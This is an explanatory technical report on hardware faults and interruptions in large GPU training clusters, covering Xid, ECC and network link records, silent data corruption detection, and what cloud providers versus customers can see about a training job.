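# Hardware fault and interruption logs in large GPU training fleets, and what they reveal about a customer's job

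## Why can one faulty part stop a job on thousands of GPUs?

Companies train large AI models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at the same time. A big cluster contains thousands of GPUs, plus the memory, cables, switches and disks that serve them, and parts of it break routinely. Operators log errors that the GPU's driver software reports, memory errors, dropped network links, and jobs that stop and restart. Engineers use these logs to find and replace bad hardware. The logs also contain some information about the work on the machines, because a single failure usually stops a large training program on every machine at once. The whole program stops because of how training divides its work among the machines.

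### Inside a training cluster

The smallest unit is the GPU with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. HBM holds the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results of the calculation. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs, ordinary processors and network cards. Providers rent out nodes, and operators generally take a whole node out of service when one part fails. GPUs in the same node exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection made by NVIDIA, which supplies most of these chips. Nodes exchange data with each other over a fast network, either InfiniBand or a form of Ethernet. All nodes also connect to shared storage, which holds the training data and saved copies of the model.

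*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a Korean maker of software for managing GPU clusters, describes a medium-sized cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs. Each GPU has 192 gigabytes of HBM. NVLink moves up to 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions, and a node's eight InfiniBand ports together carry 3.2 terabits, or 0.4 terabytes, a second. Storage traffic has its own network, so saving a copy of the model does not interfere with traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's reference design, described in *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, also uses eight-GPU nodes with separate compute and storage networks.

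In NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which the company describes as in full production, NVLink joins 72 GPUs across a whole rack, so an NVLink fault can affect more than one server. Meta has built a training network that spans several data center buildings. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Engineers therefore keep the GPUs that exchange data most often close together.

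### One step of training

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the program calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error (these values are the gradients), then applies the changes. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a step took only 6.3 seconds for a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step in their large training runs takes about 20 seconds.

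The Korean company Upstage used 60 nodes of the cluster in Lablup's report to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Each group of ten nodes, or 80 GPUs, held one full copy of the model, with only a fragment on each GPU. Such a group is called a replica, and there were six. In the main phase of training, each GPU processed 28 sequences of text per step, or 13,440 across all 480 GPUs. To process its sequences, a GPU must fetch the fragments it lacks from the other GPUs in its replica, one part of the model at a time. It then calculates gradients from its own sequences. The replicas process different text and so produce different gradients, which the GPUs must add together before any of them can update the model. Once each GPU has the total, it updates its fragment and the next step begins. Engineers call this synchronous training because all GPUs finish each step together.

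The fetching and the adding are collective operations, exchanges in which every participating GPU must take part before any can go on. NVIDIA's software library for them is NCCL. Its documentation, NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, defines the addition, known as all-reduce, for k participants as

out[i] = in0[i] + in1[i] + … + in(k−1)[i]

where each participant supplies one list of numbers and receives the same list of sums. Suppose four GPUs hold the gradients 2, 5, 1 and 4 for some parameter. Each should receive 12. If the GPU with the 4 has failed, the other three cannot form the total, and NCCL does not hand them an 8 instead. The current documentation warns of hangs, crashes or corrupted data when a participant fails to make its call. In an older edition NVIDIA put it more plainly: the others are left "waiting indefinitely". In practice a timeout ends the wait and the program exits.

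The remaining 479 GPUs cannot simply leave the dead one out, for two reasons. First, the failed GPU held a fragment of the model that its replica needs for every calculation, so the other 79 GPUs in that replica cannot complete any calculation without it. Second, the usual communication libraries fix the list of participants when the job starts and, as Salpekar and colleagues point out, do not support changing it during a run. After a failure, every GPU therefore has to set up its connections again, including those that never had a problem. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, states that "a single GPU failure may require a restart of the entire job".

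A straggler, a component that still works but has become slow, holds the whole job to its pace through the same mechanism. The other components have to wait for it at the end of each step.

A faulty GPU does not have to stop the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues wrote a version of the all-reduce operation that lets replicas leave and rejoin. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training on their share of the text. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues report that most large training systems are still fully synchronous, but an observer cannot assume that a given job is.

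### Starting, stopping and resuming

A synchronous training job also needs all its nodes before it can start. If the scheduler, the program that assigns nodes to jobs, handed them over one by one as they came free, the partly assembled job would hang as soon as NCCL tried to connect its members, and no one else could use the idle nodes it held. The scheduler on the Lablup cluster therefore grants all the requested nodes at once or queues the entire request, which is called all-or-nothing scheduling, or gang scheduling. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra, a family of language models, on a new cluster. Once that cluster opened to other users, each restarted job had to queue until enough nodes were free, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

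One missing node can keep a job from starting. On the Lablup cluster, some nodes could not rejoin the pool after a hardware repair because nobody had renewed their GPU licenses. That left fewer than 60 nodes available, and the automatic restarts failed for hours.

Operators keep spare nodes to avoid such waits. The Lablup cluster had three for its 60 training nodes. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four spares for the 60 nodes used to train K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. At Meta, when a restart involved returning all GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requesting them again, allocation alone could take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removed most of that delay.

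A job that had not saved its state would have to restart training from the beginning. The saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the parameters and the other values the training program needs to continue. To limit the delay from saving, Jiang and colleagues describe a method in which each GPU copies its state into its node's ordinary memory, which takes several seconds, then resumes training while a background process moves the copy to shared storage. Their recovery procedure is typical of large operators. Every node sends a regular signal to a control program. When a signal fails to arrive or reports an error, the control program suspends the job on all nodes and runs short hardware tests. It replaces the nodes that fail with healthy ones and resumes from the latest checkpoint. An observer of the hardware would see a fault on one node, a halt on all of them, and soon afterward a restart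 on almost the same set.

Each time a job stops, it loses the training done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. On the Lablup cluster, the program saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours during the main phase. Over 23 abnormal terminations, it lost an average of 0.98 hours of training, and loading the model and data at a restart took another 33 minutes on average. Together, that is roughly an hour and a half on 480 GPUs, or about 740 GPU-hours per stop, not counting the time it took to notice the problem and find the bad node.

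Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but interrupts training more often. The Young/Daly model, a standard approximation, gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2 × δ × M), where δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. With δ at 18 seconds and M at 56.2 hours, Lablup calculates a best interval of 45 minutes, a third of the interval in use. That threefold gap is a reason not to rely on the formula to infer, from a job's checkpoint interval, how often its owner expects failures.

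### From rare faults to frequent interruptions

In this report, a fault is a malfunction of a component, whether or not it stops a job, and an interruption is an event that stops a job, whatever its cause. One GPU on the Lablup cluster had 254 memory rows replaced by spares over about 55 days without a driver error. This was a long series of faults, with no interruption until the node stopped recognizing the GPU. Conversely, an operator who halts a job to install new firmware causes an interruption without a fault. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training running through interruptions, separates planned ones, which the system knows about in advance, from unexpected ones. Meta's Llama 3 count includes both kinds. Totals can differ even for the same cluster over the same period. In about 55 days, Lablup counted 17 failure events from its hardware monitoring and 23 abnormal terminations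 from the training program's records.

The failure rate, as the term is used here, is the number of interruptions per 1,000 node-days, where one node-day is one node in use for one day. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average running time between interruptions of a job. Take a node that causes an interruption once in 200 days, which is a failure rate of 5. For a job of 2,000 nodes:

2,000 nodes × 1/200 interruptions per node per day = 10 interruptions per day

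The job's mean time to failure (MTTF) is then 2.4 hours. A customer with one such node would wait more than half a year, on average, for a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that if each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, or about six years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have a failure every 30 minutes.

Some sources give a probability instead of a count. If each node fails on a given day with probability p, independently of the others, a job on n nodes has probability (1 − p)^n of having no node failures that day. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites a daily failure rate of 1.5% per node at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba and concludes that a system of 1,000 GPUs has an 84.8% chance of at least one failure on any day. That figure is consistent with 125 nodes of eight GPUs each, for which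 the expected number of failures is 1.9 a day.

These calculations all assume that the failure rate per server stays the same as the job grows, but Meta's own figures do not support that. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which is about nine interruptions a day at eight GPUs to a server. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes, which they describe as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. That would require a rate per server nearly three times as high. Jobs on more servers are interrupted more often, but how much more often has to be measured.

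### Provider and customer

The provider operates the machines and rents them to the customer, who runs a job on them. Much of the published evidence on failures in large training runs comes from companies that fill both roles, such as Meta and ByteDance. Their engineers know the job's size and purpose before they read any hardware logs, so they can match every fault to its effect.

Several companies split these roles when training Solar Open. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, and NVIDIA and the storage company VAST Data also took part. The five pooled their measurements, which helped them diagnose a slow start. Starting the job on 60 nodes took more than eight hours, though everyone had expected it to take minutes. Upstage's application logs showed only a delay, and the storage measurements weren't enough to identify the access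 pattern causing it. The companies lined up their data on one timeline and only then found that the program was sending the storage system huge numbers of small, scattered requests. After they fixed this, the job started in less than eight minutes.

An ordinary provider has no such arrangement with its customers. It may well know that a node failed at 3:10 and that a group of machines went quiet soon afterwards, without knowing what program ran on them. The calculations above all estimate the number of failures from a known job. The provider, or anyone else with access to its records, would have to work in the opposite direction and try to infer details of the job from faults and restarts alone, above all how many nodes it uses and how tightly they are synchronized.

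## What do Xid, ECC and link error records say, and what do they miss?

The most specific hardware records on a GPU server come from NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. When the driver detects a problem, it writes a numbered error report, which NVIDIA calls Xid. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*, the current guide to these reports, gives this example:

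`NVRM: Xid (PCI:0000:5a:00): 79, GPU has fallen off the bus.`

The driver labels its messages "NVRM", and "Xid" marks this one as an error report. The address in brackets gives the GPU's location on PCI Express (PCIe), which connects a server's main processors to its GPUs and network cards. In the usual Linux notation, 0000 is the domain (a group of buses), 5a is the bus number in hexadecimal (90 in decimal), and 00 is the device on that bus. The error code, 79, and a short description follow the address. "Fallen off the bus" means that the driver could not reach the GPU over PCIe.

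Linux stores the line, with a timestamp, in the kernel log, where the core of the operating system records its own events. The timestamp shows when the driver's attempt failed, so the GPU may have stopped responding somewhat earlier. The address identifies a GPU only within one server, and servers of the same model often use the same addresses. However, NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors* explains that the first Xid in a log follows a line that pairs the address with the GPU's permanent identifier. An operator can use that identifier to track a GPU even after technicians move it to another server.

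Some Xid lines also contain a process number, such as pid=7062, which the operating system assigns to a program running on that server. Xid lines have no field for the customer, the job or the job's other servers. Connecting a line to a job requires a separate record of which job was using the server at the time.

The code also does not establish the cause. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* lists a failed PCIe connection as a frequent cause of Xid 79, but also mentions failing GPU hardware and driver problems. Xids in general can result from faulty hardware, a bug in NVIDIA's software or a mistake in the customer's program.

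### Memory errors

Worn cells, heat or cosmic rays occasionally change bits in memory from 0 to 1 or back, at rates that differ between GPU generations. GPU memory guards against this with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits next to the data. A small textbook code shows the principle, although real memory protects much longer blocks.

Take four data bits, a, b, c and d, with the values 1, 0, 1 and 1. The memory adds three check bits, p, q and r, and sets each one so that the check bit and the data bits it covers contain an even number of ones. This gives p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0. A fourth check bit, s, makes the number of ones in all eight bits even, so here s = 0. When the memory reads the data back, it counts the ones in each group again:

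| Check bit | Data bits it covers | No flip | c flips | b and c flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | a, b, d | even | even | odd |
| q | a, c, d | even | odd | odd |
| r | b, c, d | even | odd | even |
| s | all, plus p, q and r | even | odd | even |

If c flips, checks q, r and s fail. Since c is the only data bit that q and r cover but p does not, the memory flips it back. If b and c both flip, p and q fail, as they would if only a had flipped. But s still passes, so the number of flips must be even. The memory can detect that at least two bits are wrong but not which ones, so it reports an uncorrectable error. Three flips would make s fail, and the memory would "correct" the wrong bit without warning.

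A corrected error usually only raises a counter, which operators can read with NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool. For an uncorrectable error, the driver can write Xid 48. On recent data center GPUs, the driver also marks the affected block of memory as unusable, so that no program receives it, and permanently records that the faulty row of memory cells needs replacing. It writes Xid 63 if it saves this record and Xid 64 if it fails to.

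NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* explains that every bank of memory has spare rows, and that the GPU permanently replaces a faulty row with a spare at its next reset. *ML Engineering*, an open handbook on training large models, prints a real Xid 63 line that ends "New row marked for remapping, reset gpu to activate". The job may run for a long time between that line and the reset. According to the handbook, if training does not crash, such lines often concern problems that the hardware corrects itself.

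A GPU can replace up to 512 memory rows. An NVIDIA memory-error guide (2022) sets a second limit of eight rows per bank for uncorrectable errors, and a GPU that exceeds either limit may qualify for return to the manufacturer. The GPU on the Lablup cluster with 254 replaced rows had used about half of the 512 available. Its counters recorded these replacements, but the error log did not.

An uncorrectable error also raises the risk that other programs will use the bad data. NVIDIA's A100, H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs can usually prevent this with a feature that NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists as error containment. After a contained error, Xid 94, only the program that used the bad memory has to end. After an uncontained error, Xid 95, every program on the GPU may have received wrong data, and none can restart until the operator resets the GPU. In NVIDIA's sample log lines, the reset field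 is "RST: No" for the contained error and "RST: Yes" for the uncontained one.

Containment mainly helps when several programs share a GPU. A large training job normally has its GPUs to itself and needs all of them, so a contained error will usually stop the job, just as an uncontained one would. After a contained error, though, the node can rejoin the job without a reset.

### The codes that matter

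The table below lists the codes most relevant to training jobs. For codes up to 119, the causes and advice come from *Xid Errors* and NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for support teams. NVIDIA now also publishes its catalog as a spreadsheet with entries that vary by GPU generation, which is the better source for newer GPUs where the advice differs.

| Xid | Meaning | Usual cause | NVIDIA's advice |
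|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Exception in the GPU's processing engine | Program error, typically reading past the end of an array; rarely hardware | Run hardware diagnostics; if they find nothing, debug the program |
| 31 | Access to an invalid memory address | Program error; sometimes the driver or hardware | Debug the program; file a bug report if that is inconclusive |
| 43 | Program hit a software fault and must end | Program error; the GPU stays healthy | Debug the program |
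| 45 | Driver cleared a program off the GPU | Crash, a user's stop command or an earlier fault | None; the message is informational |
| 48 | Uncorrectable ECC error | Memory fault | If 63 or 64 follows, let work on the node finish and reset the GPU; if not, run further diagnostics |
| 63 | Driver recorded a row for replacement | Memory fault | Reset the GPU when convenient; if 94 also appears, restart the affected program |
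| 64 | Driver failed to record a row for replacement | Memory fault plus a failed write | Reboot the node immediately |
| 74 | NVLink error | Faulty link, or a fault in the device at the other end | Reset the GPU or reboot the node; check the connections |
| 79 | Driver cannot reach the GPU over PCIe | Failed PCIe link, GPU or driver | Take the node out of use and report the fault |
| 94 | Contained memory error | Often an uncorrectable ECC error | Restart the affected program; reset the GPU when convenient |
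| 95 | Uncontained memory error | Often an uncorrectable ECC error | Reboot the node immediately, unless several programs share the GPU; then let the others finish and reset it |
| 119 | No reply from the GPU's built-in control processor (GSP) | Software or hardware fault | Reset the GPU or power-cycle the node if the error persists |
| 144–150 | NVLink errors on newer GPUs | Depends on the subcode | Decode the subcode and follow its catalog entry |

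Xid codes 13, 31, 43 and 45 mostly concern the customer's program. *GPU Health*, a page by the GPU rental company Modal, classes Xid 13 as non-critical and advises customers to restart the program first and see whether the code returns. Xid 45 is the most common clean-up message. The driver can write it whenever a program ends abruptly, including when a user presses Control-C. If a job ends abruptly on many nodes at once, the drivers on all of them may write it within a short time.

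Codes that look like hardware faults can have software causes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and RSC-2 with about 8,000. It attributes GSP timeouts on those clusters to a faulty software change, which Meta fixed with a driver patch. Counting those timeouts as broken GPUs would have overestimated the hardware failure rate.

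To choose a response to codes 144 to 150, the operator needs the code number, the subcode, a severity field and a string of bits to compare with patterns in the catalog. The operator also has to pick one of two encodings according to the driver version.

A code's meaning can also depend on which other codes appear. In the table, the advice for Xid 48 depends on whether Xid 63 or 64 follows. NVIDIA's catalog lists such rules, some of which require one code to be present and another absent. The operator checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first one that fits, so an operator working from a copy of the log with some codes filtered out could apply the wrong rule.

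### Switches, PCIe and network links

In many eight-GPU servers, NVLink traffic passes through separate chips called NVSwitches. Their driver reports errors in the kernel log, much as the GPU driver does, and NVIDIA calls these reports SXids, for "switch Xids". A serious NVSwitch fault can abort running programs and prevent new ones from starting. A healthy GPU may also log an NVLink error, Xid 74, because a GPU connected to it failed and the link between them went down.

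PCIe errors can appear in Linux's messages about the bus, as Xid 79 from the GPU driver, and in the event log of the server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware. Kokolis and colleagues name a failed GPU and poor electrical contacts as likely causes.

Network cards have a different driver and do not produce Xids. NVIDIA's cards, which serve both InfiniBand and Ethernet networks, write lines like this one from NVIDIA's *NIC Health Monitor*:

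`mlx5_core 0000:12:00.0: Port module event: module 0, Cable unplugged`

mlx5_core is the network driver, and the address again gives the device's place on PCIe. The rest of the line means that the card detected that a cable was removed from its port. The severity label on a log line is a poor guide to the effect on a job. NVIDIA's monitoring software classes this line as non-fatal, even though the port is then down, because a separate check of the port's state decides whether the node is usable.

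A link flap occurs when a network link drops and soon returns. Whether it stops a job depends mostly on whether the link returns before the communication software times out. Flaps are easy to miss. Meta's clusters run many of their health checks every five minutes. A check that reads only a port's current state would not detect a three-second drop between readings, but a counter of state changes would record it.

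InfiniBand link errors contributed heavily to job failures on Meta's clusters, but Kokolis and colleagues found that a handful of nodes caused most of these errors during a short period in the summer of 2024. A large number of link errors may come from a few bad connections, so it doesn't necessarily mean the whole network is unreliable.

### From log lines to faults

One failure can appear in several records, so counting log lines does not give the number of faults. Xid 79 accompanied 43% of PCIe errors on RSC-1 and 63% on RSC-2. In 21% of cases on RSC-1 and 49% on RSC-2, the management controller also recorded a "Critical Interrupt", so what was probably one problem produced three types of record.

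These overlaps are much less common for hardware failures in general. Only 3% of hardware failures on RSC-1 and 5% on RSC-2 had another event of similar priority at the same time. But Kokolis and colleagues counted health check alerts, and a single alert can stand for many raw log lines, so someone working from the kernel log has to merge more entries.

Monitoring software can also add duplicates. NVIDIA's *Syslog Health Monitor* describes one check for Xids and another for GPUs that have fallen off the bus, so a single Xid 79 may trigger both. By design, the monitor sends each match as a separate event, and a central program identifies which events are related.

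The following invented log shows how the merging works. A GPU at address 5a:00 fails on a node with eight GPUs:

| Time | Record | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10:02 | Linux reports a PCIe error at 5a:00 | 1 |
| 03:10:02 | GPU driver writes Xid 79 for 5a:00 | 1 |
| 03:10:03 | Management controller records a Critical Interrupt | 1 |
| 03:10:03 | NVSwitch driver writes SXids for the links to 5a:00 | 2 |
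| 03:10:40 | Program exits; GPU driver writes Xid 45 for the other seven GPUs | 7 |
| 03:52:10 | GPU driver writes Xid 63 for a different GPU, 9b:00 | 1 |

The operator first groups the lines by time, starting a new group whenever ten minutes pass without a record. This puts the first 12 lines in one group and the last line in another. The operator then checks whether the records in a group could have the same cause. Here they could, because the loss of the GPU on PCIe explains the switch errors and the end of the program explains the seven clean-up messages. The log therefore has nine Xid lines but only two faults: the lost GPU, which interrupted the job, and a bad memory row on another GPU, which did not.

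The result depends on the length of the gap. With a limit of 30 seconds, the seven Xid 45 lines would look like a third event. With a limit of one hour, the memory fault would be merged into the first group. There is no standard limit. Kokolis and colleagues attributed a job's failure to any problem that a health check detected in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended.

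Merging records across nodes is harder. If the job in the example ran on 60 nodes, the drivers on the other 59 might write 472 more Xid 45 lines, eight per node. Grouping the lines separately for each node would count one interruption as 60. To merge them correctly, the operator has to know that the 60 nodes were running the same job. An outside observer who merges records by time alone is assuming that nodes with errors at about the same time shared a job, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

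### Faults that leave no Xid

An Xid log can also miss failures entirely. The corresponding Xid was missing for 57% of PCIe failures on RSC-1 and 37% on RSC-2. These failures made the GPU inaccessible, and Meta caught them because a separate health check tested PCIe directly. When a whole node stops responding, it may not log its own failure. Meta's scheduler detects such cases when the node's regular signal stops arriving.

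A network card can fail while its link looks healthy. *NIC Health Monitor* describes a case in which the card's internal software has stopped, but the port still shows as active and the error counters are normal. The card's driver sends it a command, waits for an answer, typically for 60 seconds, and then logs "timeout. Will cause a leak of a command resource". Programs on the node can no longer use the card properly, but the GPU driver reports no error.

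Another example is a PCIe connection that comes up at reduced speed. If only eight of a GPU's sixteen data lanes connect, the GPU still works, but with half the bandwidth to the rest of the server. The driver can still reach the GPU, so the fault should not trigger an Xid 79, but the node may become a straggler. To find slow nodes, NVIDIA's triage guide recommends timing an all-reduce between pairs of nodes. If a pair is slow, the operator tests each of its nodes with a new partner to find the slow one.

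Hangs are even more ambiguous. PyTorch, the software framework behind many training programs, reports a timeout when a collective operation has not finished within several minutes. The GPU that reports the timeout may be healthy and just waiting for another GPU whose program got stuck loading data and never started the operation. Kokolis and colleagues list the user's program, the system software and the hardware as possible sources of such timeouts, and warn that engineers often blame the network by mistake. The kernel logs can be empty throughout the wait, and the Xid 45 messages that appear when the program exits may all come from healthy GPUs.

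### Silent data corruption

The hardest faults to find are silent data corruptions, in which a GPU calculates a wrong result and nothing raises an error. The next all-reduce can spread a single wrong number to every GPU in the job, and the resulting damage to the model may look like normal fluctuations in training.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance looks for such errors during training. Its system, AEGIS, first runs checks that need little compute on the calculations, then confirms anything suspicious. This system is unrelated to Alibaba's Aegis, a tool for diagnosing failed training jobs.

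One of these checks concerns the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), the most common calculation in training. If the GPU multiplies A by B to get C, the row totals of C must equal the product of A and the row totals of B. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

row totals of C: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93

row totals of B: 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15

A × row totals of B: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

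If a faulty GPU returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97, which does not match 93. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

In practice, the two totals rarely agree exactly, because training programs round numbers to 16 bits to save time, and the rounding can hide a small error. AEGIS takes its totals from the more precise 32-bit sums that the GPU keeps while multiplying, before the GPU rounds them. When Lei and colleagues inserted artificial errors, a version of the check that used the rounded numbers reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

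AEGIS also checks calculations that training programs already do twice. To save memory, these programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later in the step. The two results should match bit for bit, so AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each, compares them, and treats a mismatch as sufficient proof of corruption. This works for many operations besides multiplication. When the row totals disagree, AEGIS needs confirmation, so it saves a small part of the inputs and repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports corruption only if the repeated result differs from the original.

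ByteDance ran AEGIS on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs for 146 days. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. The deterministic checks on repeated calculations found 12 of the incidents, and the other checks found 6. Only 3 of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a result that was no longer a valid number.

Averaged over the whole period, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have had one such incident about every eight days. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for Meta, and at that rate the same job would have about 23 ordinary interruptions in eight days. The comparison is rough, since the companies and machines differ, but silent corruption appears to account for a small share of the problems in a large run. Incidents also became less frequent as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs, falling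 from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

The true number of incidents may be higher, because AEGIS checks row totals for only a sample of calculations, to limit the slowdown, and does not cover every operation. ByteDance looked for missed cases by rerunning entire training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes, and found one more faulty GPU.

Testing GPUs before a job starts would not have prevented most of these incidents. Lei and colleagues took eight machines that had previously corrupted data and ran a training task ten times on each. AEGIS detected the fault on all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected it on two. The comparison favors AEGIS somewhat, because ByteDance tests all GPUs before use and these eight machines had already passed. An earlier ByteDance paper put the detection rate of such tests at about 70%.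 These faults are hard to detect because they appear only occasionally and only with certain inputs. One faulty GPU gave a wrong result in only one of 50 runs of the same small training program.

One of the eight machines had a memory fault that ECC should have caught. The training program saved a number in GPU memory, and when it read the number back, a single bit had changed. ECC can correct one flipped bit, but it neither corrected nor reported this one. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC protection failed. The bit may instead have changed on its way to memory, before the GPU calculated the check bits, in which case ECC would have protected a number that was already wrong.

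Restarting a machine can hide such a fault for a time. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in one GPU, ByteDance rebooted the GPU and it passed every test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool found the same fault.

When AEGIS confirms a corruption, the operator can remove the GPU and restart the job from an earlier checkpoint. Someone with only the hardware logs would see the job stop and lose a node for no apparent reason, because the evidence of corruption comes from checks inside the training program.

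## Which of these records does the cloud provider hold, and which stay with the customer?

On a rented server, the provider may not have the Xid lines, because the GPU driver writes them to the kernel log of an operating system that the customer often installs and controls. Other records come from equipment that customers cannot reach, such as network switches and the server's management controller.

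### Three ways to rent a GPU

A bare metal customer gets a whole physical server and runs an operating system directly on it. A customer with a virtual machine (VM) also runs its own operating system, but on top of a hypervisor, the provider's program for dividing up a server's hardware. For training, the hypervisor usually passes whole GPUs through to the VM, where the driver controls them directly. In a managed training service, the provider sets up the operating system and the driver, and the customer submits jobs, often as containers (packages that hold a program and its libraries). Containers use the server's kernel, so the Xid lines go to a log that the provider can read.

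According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*, customers install the NVIDIA driver themselves, and Xid messages go to a log file inside the VM. Google asks customers who open a support case to send a bug report from NVIDIA's tool, complete NCCL logs, the command that fails and a list of all the machines in the cluster, from which Google can tell roughly how big the job is.

Messages from the network card, such as "Cable unplugged", also go to the customer's kernel log, but the switch at the other end of the cable keeps its own record. The GPU stores the ECC counters. Customers read them through the driver, and some providers can obtain them without using the driver.

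The table shows who normally holds each record. The entries are based partly on who runs each system and partly on the provider documents discussed below. Individual contracts can differ.

| Record | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Managed training service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xid lines | Customer | Customer | Both |
| ECC counters | Customer; on some newer machines also the provider | Customer; on some newer machines also the provider | Both |
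| Network card log | Customer | Customer | Both |
| Switch logs and link counters | Provider, which may share some | Provider, which may share some | Provider, which may share some |
| Management controller | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| GPU power readings | Both | Both | Both |
| Scheduler records | Customer | Customer, unless the provider runs the scheduler | Both |
| Requests to replace a node | Both | Both | Both, though the provider often replaces nodes unasked |

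### What providers measure from outside

*GCE GPU monitoring guide*, by Google employees abhijithmp and Ketkar, distinguishes "out-of-band" measurements, which Google collects at the infrastructure layer, from "in-band" measurements, which come from software inside the customer's operating system. The guide also applies to bare metal machines with supported GPUs.

Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* lists the measurements for machines that customers have reserved, including each GPU's power draw and temperature, whether its processors are busy, and how many times per minute its network link changes state. For the A4X, A4X Max and A5X series, Google also counts uncorrectable memory errors, row replacements and fatal PCIe errors. Google can therefore learn of many of the faults behind Xid 48 or Xid 79 on these machines without seeing the Xid line.

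For A4X and A4X Max, Google also publishes data from the switches that connect the servers, including link flaps and dropped packets. These records include a reservation ID, so Google can match a flapping port to a particular customer.

However, Google uses the term "out-of-band" loosely. Under that heading, abhijithmp and Ketkar list data on NCCL operations, even though a library inside the customer's system gathers it. Other items may also depend on software there. Their list covers only what Google shows its customers. It leaves out spot machines, which Google rents cheaply and can reclaim at short notice, but Google may still monitor their hardware for its own purposes.

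Whenever a VM stops, Google writes an interruption report that gives the cause, for example planned maintenance, a critical failure or a shutdown by the customer. The first report usually appears within an hour and the final diagnosis within 72 hours. These reports cover machines, not jobs, so Google has no reason to write one if a training program crashes on 60 nodes but the VMs keep running.

Other providers monitor hardware under a customer's operating system. Oracle's *Compute Health Monitoring for Bare Metal Instances* describes emails that warn the customer, within one business day, of faults in a server's memory, processors, PCI subsystem or management controller. Microsoft combines data from the top-of-rack switch, the host server and its internal monitoring to work out why a machine in its Azure cloud failed. Azure can also warn customers before a failing server affects their VMs,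 according to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*.

### Software inside the customer's machine

Some providers also collect data from inside the customer's system, a few of them by default. Google's Collective Communication Analyzer (CoMMA) is a library that NCCL loads when a job starts. Google Cloud turns it on automatically in certain software images, including the standard node images for its managed Kubernetes service. By default, CoMMA records NCCL operations with their metadata and completion times.

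Google Cloud's *Enable, disable, and configure CoMMA* explains that the default setting sends this data to Google. Customers can instead save the data only in a local file, which Google cannot read, or turn collection off.

Google uses the data to find stragglers and hung nodes. It has to know which nodes take part in a collective operation to find the one holding it up, so this data should reveal a job's size and synchronization far more directly than fault logs. Straggler detection does not work without CoMMA on most machine types, although Google Cloud advertises it as an "always-on service".

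CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, has a similar plugin for its clusters that use Slurm, a common scheduler. CoreWeave's *Enable GPU Straggler Detection* states that current versions have it on by default. Nebius, another GPU cloud, has customers turn on the equivalent tool for each job, according to its *NCCL Inspector*.

Providers that manage the nodes often read Xid codes too. CoreWeave's *How do I interpret GPU health events?* describes dashboards with Xid counts, and software that automatically takes nodes with hardware faults out of service. Crusoe's *Instance Health* describes a node health status based partly on Xid codes.

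At Google, who holds these records depends on how the customer builds its cluster. Google sets up NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software in advance on its managed Kubernetes service and on clusters built with its Cluster Toolkit, but the customer has to configure it on other VMs. abhijithmp and Ketkar list critical Xid failures among the reasons for urgent repairs but don't explain how Google detects them.

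### Reporting a faulty node

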